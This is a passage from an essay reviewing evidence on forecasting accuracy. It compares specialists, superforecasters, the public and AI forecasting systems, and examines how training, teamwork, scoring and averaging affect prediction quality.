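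Specialist knowledge helped only slightly. Teams with a member who had published research on the measure they were forecasting were more accurate, but having such a member accounted for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. Experience of forecasting tournaments accounted for about 1%. The teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy.

How the scientists used their knowledge mattered more. About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition without modelling the data. In the first tournament, only the teams that used the data did better than the public. Simple statistical models also did better than complicated ones, as Dawes would have expected.

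The data may also explain why the public did so much better here than in the institute's tournament. Someone who looks at a chart and continues the line is applying a simple rule, and simple rules are hard to beat. Grossmann and colleagues suggest several reasons why the scientists did poorly. Social scientists mostly study individuals and small groups, and the effects they find may not hold for a whole country. They are also trained to put explaining past data ahead of predicting new data.

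Stefano DellaVigna and Devin Pope (2018) asked 208 academic experts to predict the results of an experiment, a task closer to their daily work. Online workers earned money by pressing two keys in alternation, and the researchers varied the pay or encouragement they offered. The experts predicted how hard people would work under 15 of these schemes. The average of their forecasts was close to the truth and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Experts with more citations, a higher rank or experience of similar experiments were no more accurate than the others.

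As a group, the experts predicted the amount of effort better than non-experts did, but they were no better at ranking the schemes from least to most effective. This bears on Cochrane's defence of economists, who in his view know what a policy would do even when they can't say what will happen next. An experiment is a fair test of that claim because the researchers carry out each policy. Cochrane expects experts to be surer of the direction of an effect than of its size, but here their advantage over non-experts was in predicting size. However, results from a key-pressing task may not apply to a trillion-dollar stimulus.

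### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Specialists have shown a clear advantage in at least one field. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 how likely particular countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether borders would change in 40 cases, through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues could not score the last of these answers until 2022.

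They counted people as specialists if the subject was a large part of their careers or, in 1997, if they had written about it. The others were well-educated generalists. The table gives average Brier scores across the three periods. The last row is the score for giving every case the overall base rate, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Forecaster | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
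| Specialists in the subject | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists | 0.057 | 0.092 |
| Base rate, known with hindsight | about 0.08 | about 0.13 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists' score was 40% lower than the generalists' (lower is better). Nearly all of the advantage came from discrimination, the ability to distinguish events that will happen from those that won't. The specialists don't appear to have exaggerated the danger more than the generalists did, even though they make a living from it. When they put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists.

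Specialists in border disputes had no advantage. This may be because a country needs years to build a nuclear bomb, and a specialist can watch it acquire the uranium and the engineers, whereas a border can move after a sudden war or political collapse. Kahneman and Klein would say that only nuclear proliferation offers valid cues.

The nuclear result rests on very little evidence. Only three countries on the list changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and 15 specialists took part. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale that forced them to round small probabilities to 0 or 10%. The base rate was also easy to beat, because it treated Sweden and Pakistan alike. A rule based only on whether a country had an active weapons programme would have been harder to beat.

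The specialists were also lucky. They put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% and the generalists put it at 18%, so a war would have made the specialists look worse than the generalists.

### Forecasting AI progress

Specialists and superforecasters tied overall in the institute's tournament, but they differed greatly on AI. The table shows the probabilities that each group gave to what happened on three standard tests of AI systems and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached gold-medal level there in July 2025.

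| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the specialists' average Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. All four outcomes happened because AI progressed faster than almost anyone expected, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones.

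The specialists were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The specialists' median forecast had been $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while the specialists had expected 600,000 and the superforecasters 320,000.

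In these cases, the specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, and their forecasts were more accurate only where progress was fast. They may have understood AI better, or they may just have been enthusiastic about technology, which helped their accuracy in one field and hurt it in another.

Since then, forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

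Company leaders have a financial interest in promising rapid progress, so their good forecasting record isn't necessarily a sign of insight. Similarly, a strategist who is always bullish looks accurate in a rising market.

Specialists made some of the largest errors. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI appears to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

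Forecasts of the wider economy were more accurate. Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

### When trends and base rates part company

Starting from the base rate is usually good advice, but no AI system had ever won an olympiad gold medal, so the base rate was zero, however quickly the systems were improving. A forecast of "no change" also ignores the rate of improvement.

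Predicting no change and extrapolating the trend give nearly the same forecast for a quantity that moves slowly. The two forecasts differ greatly when change is fast, and so do forecasts based on different ways of drawing the trend. For example, if an AI system's score on a test has risen from 5% to 10% in the past six months, the forecast for six months from now is 10% assuming no change, 15% if the score rises in a straight line, and 20% if it doubles again.

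| Rule | Forecast in 6 months | Forecast in 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 10% |
| Straight line: add 5 points every six months | 15% | 25% |
| S-curve: multiply the odds by 2.1 every six months | 19% | 51% |
| Doubling every six months | 20% | 80% |

The S-curve accounts for the 100% limit on scores. The three trend rules differ by at most five points over six months but by up to 55 points over 18 months, although all three fit the same two figures.

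Todd made this kind of mistake in August 2025, when he joined a forecasting panel and predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. Most of the panel's forecasts were lower, but the actual score was about 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He was also unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between that and the earlier one, but the faster pace continued.

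That compromise was reasonable at the time. A forecaster who assumed that every fast trend would continue would have done well on AI in these years but badly on a technology that stalled. Subject knowledge ought to help most here, by showing which trends have underlying causes that could sustain them. In early 2025, for instance, Todd argued that all four main sources of AI progress would keep contributing until 2028, and so far they have.

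Some forecasters did well at predicting AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey whose median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The respondents underestimated scores on a test of simple computer tasks (60% against 72.6%) and on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where their forecast was 20 points too low.

### AI systems as generalist forecasters

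AI systems now make forecasts too, and they are extreme generalists, with some knowledge of nearly every subject. The Forecasting Research Institute compares them with superforecasters on an ongoing test called ForecastBench. A program generates some of the questions from databases of share prices, conflicts and economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus.

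In July 2026 the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several AI systems from superforecasters by their accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final figure. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms. But the margins of error were wide, so the results don't rule out a difference in accuracy.

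A perfect forecaster scores 100, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 50 (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The last column gives the approximate equivalent Brier scores.

| Forecaster | ForecastBench score, October 2026 | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
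| Language models without special tuning | Just over 61 | 0.15 |
| 50% every time | 50 | 0.25 |

Untuned language models were trained on more text about most subjects than any specialist could read, yet they scored slightly below ordinary people at forecasting. The best systems also search for current information and combine several forecasts. Similarly, using the data and averaging forecasts helped human forecasters more than specialist knowledge did.

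Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity in *Not So Fast*. It objects that the institute is comparing today's AI systems with people who answered different questions in July 2024. The institute adjusts for how hard the questions were, but accepts that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

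The company also complains that the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating normally make forecasts more accurate. This could well have lowered the human scores. Some AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. When the institute showed an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

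Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how much subject knowledge improves forecasts, and one of its examples is weak. Before the Federal Reserve cut interest rates in September 2025, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100%, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. If the market's figure was 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score for this single event was better by about 0.006.

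Metaculus runs a contest in which its professional forecasters and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, so the comparison does not rely on old scores. The figures below, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), are the AI team's average points per question relative to the professionals, where zero means a tie.

| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
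| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten beat every individual AI system. The questions are short-term, as Good Judgment points out, so the results are weak evidence about forecasts for five or 25 years ahead.

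Nor do they cover conditional forecasts, which Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, lists among the abilities that researchers still have to test.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because people are already close to the limit of what can be predicted. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, which quotes them, there should be a decisive answer within two years. If AI systems level off near the superforecasters, the explanation that experts do poorly because their environment is hard to predict will look stronger, but if the systems pull well ahead, experts have been missing available evidence.

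## Do training, scoring and feedback improve forecasters?

If a short course and regular scoring quickly made people more accurate, missing feedback and weak rewards for accuracy would explain much of experts' poor records. Errors that persisted through years of clear feedback would more likely come from how people think or from how little anyone can know in advance.

Most of the evidence comes from one large experiment. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which funds research for US intelligence agencies, began a four-year contest in which five university-based teams estimated the probabilities of world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* cites the project's own account that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than the other four teams'.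 Those forecasts combined many people's estimates with statistical algorithms, so the margin does not measure how much any individual improved.

### Random assignment in the Good Judgment Project

The project also ran experiments on its volunteers, and *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the first two years. The 2,246 people who started were amateurs, all with a bachelor's degree. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and the volunteers could change their forecasts during that time.

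Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to about 45 minutes of training in probability, which taught them to start from base rates, average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence. They also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams, whose members shared news and criticised one another's reasoning. The table shows average Brier scores in the second year. These are half the figures Mellers and colleagues reported, because they used Brier's original scale.

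| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| In a team, untrained | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| In a team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Training reduced the scores of people working alone by 8% or 9% (lower is better). Teamwork reduced untrained people's scores by 17% in the first week and 38% in the last, when members had more news to share. Training added little for people already in teams. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that training improved scores by 6% to 11% over all four years, a good result for less than an hour of training.

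Training also improved calibration, but every group remained somewhat overconfident, especially when people were certain. Forecasts of 100% made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time, much like the "sure things" of Tetlock's original experts. Those made in the last fifth were right about 90% of the time.

The experiment provides less evidence about the effect of scoring because it had no unscored group for comparison. Volunteers in every group saw their own Brier scores and a leader board of the best 10% in their group. Financial rewards for accuracy can't explain why the volunteers were only slightly overconfident, because the project paid them a flat $150 for the first year and $250 for the second.

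Forecasters who use good methods can still do worse than others on a single question. In September 2011 the project asked whether a clash involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate, and lowered their estimates as nothing happened. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 0.72 on the question, worse than untrained people working alone, who scored 0.66.

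### Picking superforecasters

After the first year, the project took the five best forecasters from each of its 12 experimental groups, called them superforecasters and put them in five elite teams of 12. In the second year they didn't fall back towards the average, as they should have if their good scores had been luck, and they beat everyone else by a wide margin. Mellers and colleagues reported the same result for a second year running in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (2015).

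All 60 superforecasters joined elite teams, so the experiment can't separate the skill they already had from what they gained by working together. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members, and answering 95 questions each instead of 61. But luck alone is a poor explanation for their results, because ordinary forecasters' skill was also surprisingly consistent over time. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that the better forecasters among its 743 participants tended to have higher cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds.

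### What the training changed

Mellers and her colleagues had expected training to work by reducing biases such as neglect of base rates. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, tested this by dividing forecasters' errors into three parts. Bias is a tendency to set probabilities too high or too low on average. Partial information is a shortage of relevant evidence. Noise is variation in the forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

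Their example is a game in which a researcher flips a coin twice and people estimate the chance of two heads. Someone who hears the first result should say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Someone who hears the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first will vary their estimates just as much, but the variation is pure noise.

Training, teamwork and elite teams improved accuracy mainly by reducing noise. According to *Forecasting Accuracy*, a summary on the blog Entropic Thoughts, training reduced noise a little and teamwork reduced it a lot. Teamwork also gave people better information on short-term questions and reduced bias on long-term ones.

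Overconfidence may still have mattered, because the model counts much of it as noise. Suppose a forecaster's evidence justifies 60% for half of the events and 40% for the rest, but she always says 80% and 20%. Her average forecast is 50%, which is correct, so she has no bias in the model's sense. The model measures noise as the variance of her forecasts minus their covariance with the outcomes. Her noise is therefore 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, although she is perfectly consistent. If a course taught her to say 60% and 40%, her noise would fall to zero. The result therefore supports the judgment explanation, but it can't show how much inconsistency and excessive certainty each contribute.

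### Easy questions and late answers

The volunteers chose which questions to answer and when. Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* that these choices distorted the results. They reanalysed the first two years with a method from educational testing that estimates a person's ability from their answers. After they adjusted for differences in question choice and timing, the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, largely disappeared or, in some cases, reversed.

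Timing could have affected people's scores, because the project scored them only on the days after their first forecast on a question, and the last days were much easier. In the table, untrained people working alone scored 0.230 in the first week and a better 0.130 in the last, so someone who always waited could have looked far more skilled than someone who answered at once.

Mellers and colleagues compared people within each question, which allows for difficulty, and the benefits remained after they accounted for when people first answered and how often they updated. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), including Tetlock and Mellers, also found in *An IRT forecasting model* that estimates of skill adjusted for question difficulty were closely related to Brier scores.

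In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies to the critics that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. That is reasonable for a gambler, who can decline to bet, but an intelligence analyst usually has to answer a minister's question, and an answer that arrives in the final week is of little use to the minister. For such forecasters, the critics' narrower idea of ability seems more useful. Mellers has proposed a joint experiment with the critics in which everyone would answer the same questions in the same period, and the Mack Institute at the Wharton business school has funded it.

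Other tests of training have given mixed results. In a later tournament described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), people who trained for about 30 minutes did more than half a standard deviation better than a control group that read popular articles about forecasting. But *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) found no reliable gain in accuracy from training among 413 newcomers to the Good Judgment Project in its last three years, although the 214 who had been trained reasoned more in the way the course taught and wrote longer explanations. The gain from training in the project's second year was about 0.3 standard deviations, judging by Mellers and colleagues' test statistics. A sample of 413 would detect a gain that large about five times in six, so the later result is mild evidence that newcomers benefited less.

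### Analysts who were too cautious

Some professionals forecast well without being paid for their scores or competing in a tournament. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from about six years of reports by a Canadian intelligence unit. The analysts used phrases with assigned probabilities, such as "very unlikely" for one in ten and "almost certain" for nine in ten. Their calibration and discrimination were very good.

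When the analysts' probabilities were off, they were mostly too cautious. Mandel reported in Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, that they were even more underconfident on the harder forecasts, which somewhat surprised him. He also reported that senior analysts were better than junior ones at discrimination, meaning telling apart events that would and would not happen. Experience may have improved their forecasting, or the unit may have promoted its better forecasters.

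In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but worried that these analysts were not comparable with Tetlock's original experts. The analysts made their forecasts as part of their ordinary work, and some of the forecasts were probably easy. One of Mandel's examples is that two countries were very unlikely to start an offensive war within six months, which a base rate would also have suggested.

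Even so, the study is hard to reconcile with the idea that political experts are overconfident by nature. It fits the incentive explanation better, because the analysts were more cautious on matters more important to policy, where a mistake would presumably have had worse consequences for them.

### Feedback that people underuse

Finance chiefs can compare their stock-market forecasts with the actual return a year later, yet most continue to give ranges that are too narrow. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) tracked 14,800 one-year forecasts of the S&P 500. When the market's return fell outside a finance chief's range, the next range was about 7.5 percentage points wider, according to Benefits Canada, a trade magazine. It would have needed to be another 23.1 points wider to be well calibrated, so the correction was about a quarter of what was needed.

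Widening the range only partly after one miss can be sensible, because even a perfectly calibrated 80% range misses one year in five. Finance chiefs also get few chances to learn, since someone who answers for ten years sees only ten separate annual returns. But even those with the longest records, who should have learned the most, were not well calibrated. Boutros and colleagues conclude that finance chiefs do learn from their misses, but not enough, because they start with strong beliefs that the market moves little.

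Experiments on the public suggest a similar problem. In *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* (2013), Albert Mannes and Don Moore measured people's confidence without asking for it. They asked people to estimate an uncertain quantity and varied the penalties for guessing too high and too low. If the penalty for guessing too high is three times as large, the best answer has only a 25% chance of being too high. Someone whose typical error is five units should therefore answer about 3.4 units below her best estimate. If she goes only 1.3 units below it, she is acting as though her typical error were two units.

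The Association for Psychological Science's *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors* reports that people adjusted their estimates by less than their knowledge justified, and that the more confident they were, the less they adjusted in response to feedback. Overconfidence can therefore persist, because the people who most need correcting respond least to feedback.

### Why averaging helps when nobody improves

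An organisation can get better forecasts without making any forecaster better, for example by averaging their forecasts. If one person gives an event a 90% chance and another gives it 30%, the average is 60%.

| Forecast | Brier score if the event happens | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Score of the average forecast, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

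The average forecast scores 0.09 better than the two people do on average, whatever happens. That is the square of 0.3, the distance of each forecast from 60%. In general,

score of the average forecast = average score − variance of the forecasts.

One of the two always beats the average, but a client seldom knows in advance which one. The formula also shows that averaging fails when everybody gives the same forecast, because the variance is then zero and averaging does nothing to reduce the error they share.

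Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduce bias and make better use of the information that different people hold.

A plain average of forecasts can be too cautious. If two people start from even odds, and each has independent evidence that justifies 70%, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3. Together, the two pieces justify odds of 49 to 9, or 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm therefore pushed the average away from 50%. It also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted old forecasts. Averaging may help explain why political prices on Kalshi were too close to 50%.

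Selecting skilled forecasters also helps. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) found in *Crowd Prediction Systems* that small crowds of elite forecasters were more accurate than larger crowds of less skilled ones. Whether forecasters traded in a market or stated probabilities made no clear difference to accuracy.

### Finding good forecasters sooner

Finding those elite forecasters is slow. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) describe the standard method as starting with thousands of people, asking them at least 100 questions whose answers will be known within six to nine months, and keeping the top 2%. Few employers could do this, and the method doesn't work for questions about the next decade.

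Scoring people against the crowd's forecast while the questions are still open is faster than waiting for the outcomes, and it removes much of the luck. Suppose the crowd rightly gives each event a 60% chance, and people are scored by their squared distance from the crowd. Someone who says 60% then beats someone who says 50% by 0.01 on every question. Detecting that lead from outcomes would take hundreds of questions. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a post in the newsletter Telling the Future, reports that such methods are almost as good as waiting for the outcomes, although someone who is right when the crowd is wrong will score badly.

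Atanasov, Ezra Karger and Tetlock developed a scoring method for finding skilled forecasters faster, described in *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (circulated in 2023, published in 2025). Another group has built a one-hour test. It explains 75% of the variation in forecasters' accuracy according to an abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, and more than 60% according to the newsletter. Either figure would be remarkable for such a short test, though it is easier to prepare for than a year of real questions.

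### Why so few forecasters keep score

Despite these methods, most intelligence organisations do not track how accurate they are, according to Mandel and Irwin's *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (2021). Friedman and Zeckhauser's *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* (2014) quotes a scholar who asks how bad the record is and answers that "no one knows". Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues argue in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that public contests would make such records visible and improve debate.

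Cost is a weak excuse for not scoring forecasters, given how little the Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers. Reputation is a better one, because a bank's chief economist mostly stands to lose from a contest that could make an unknown volunteer's name. If she scored no better than a base rate, clients might ask what they were paying for. Even a good economist could rank near the bottom for decades through bad luck if her bank published only a few forecasts a year.

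Broadcasters have less to gain from keeping scores, if Hanson is right that audiences don't much care about accuracy. Ministries have secrets to protect, and a stated probability gives their opponents something to quote when things go wrong. But secrecy is no reason to avoid keeping scores internally, as the Canadian study shows.

The Philadelphia Fed's anonymous survey lets economists take part without risking embarrassment and lets researchers measure the profession's errors. But it doesn't help a client decide which of those economists to trust.
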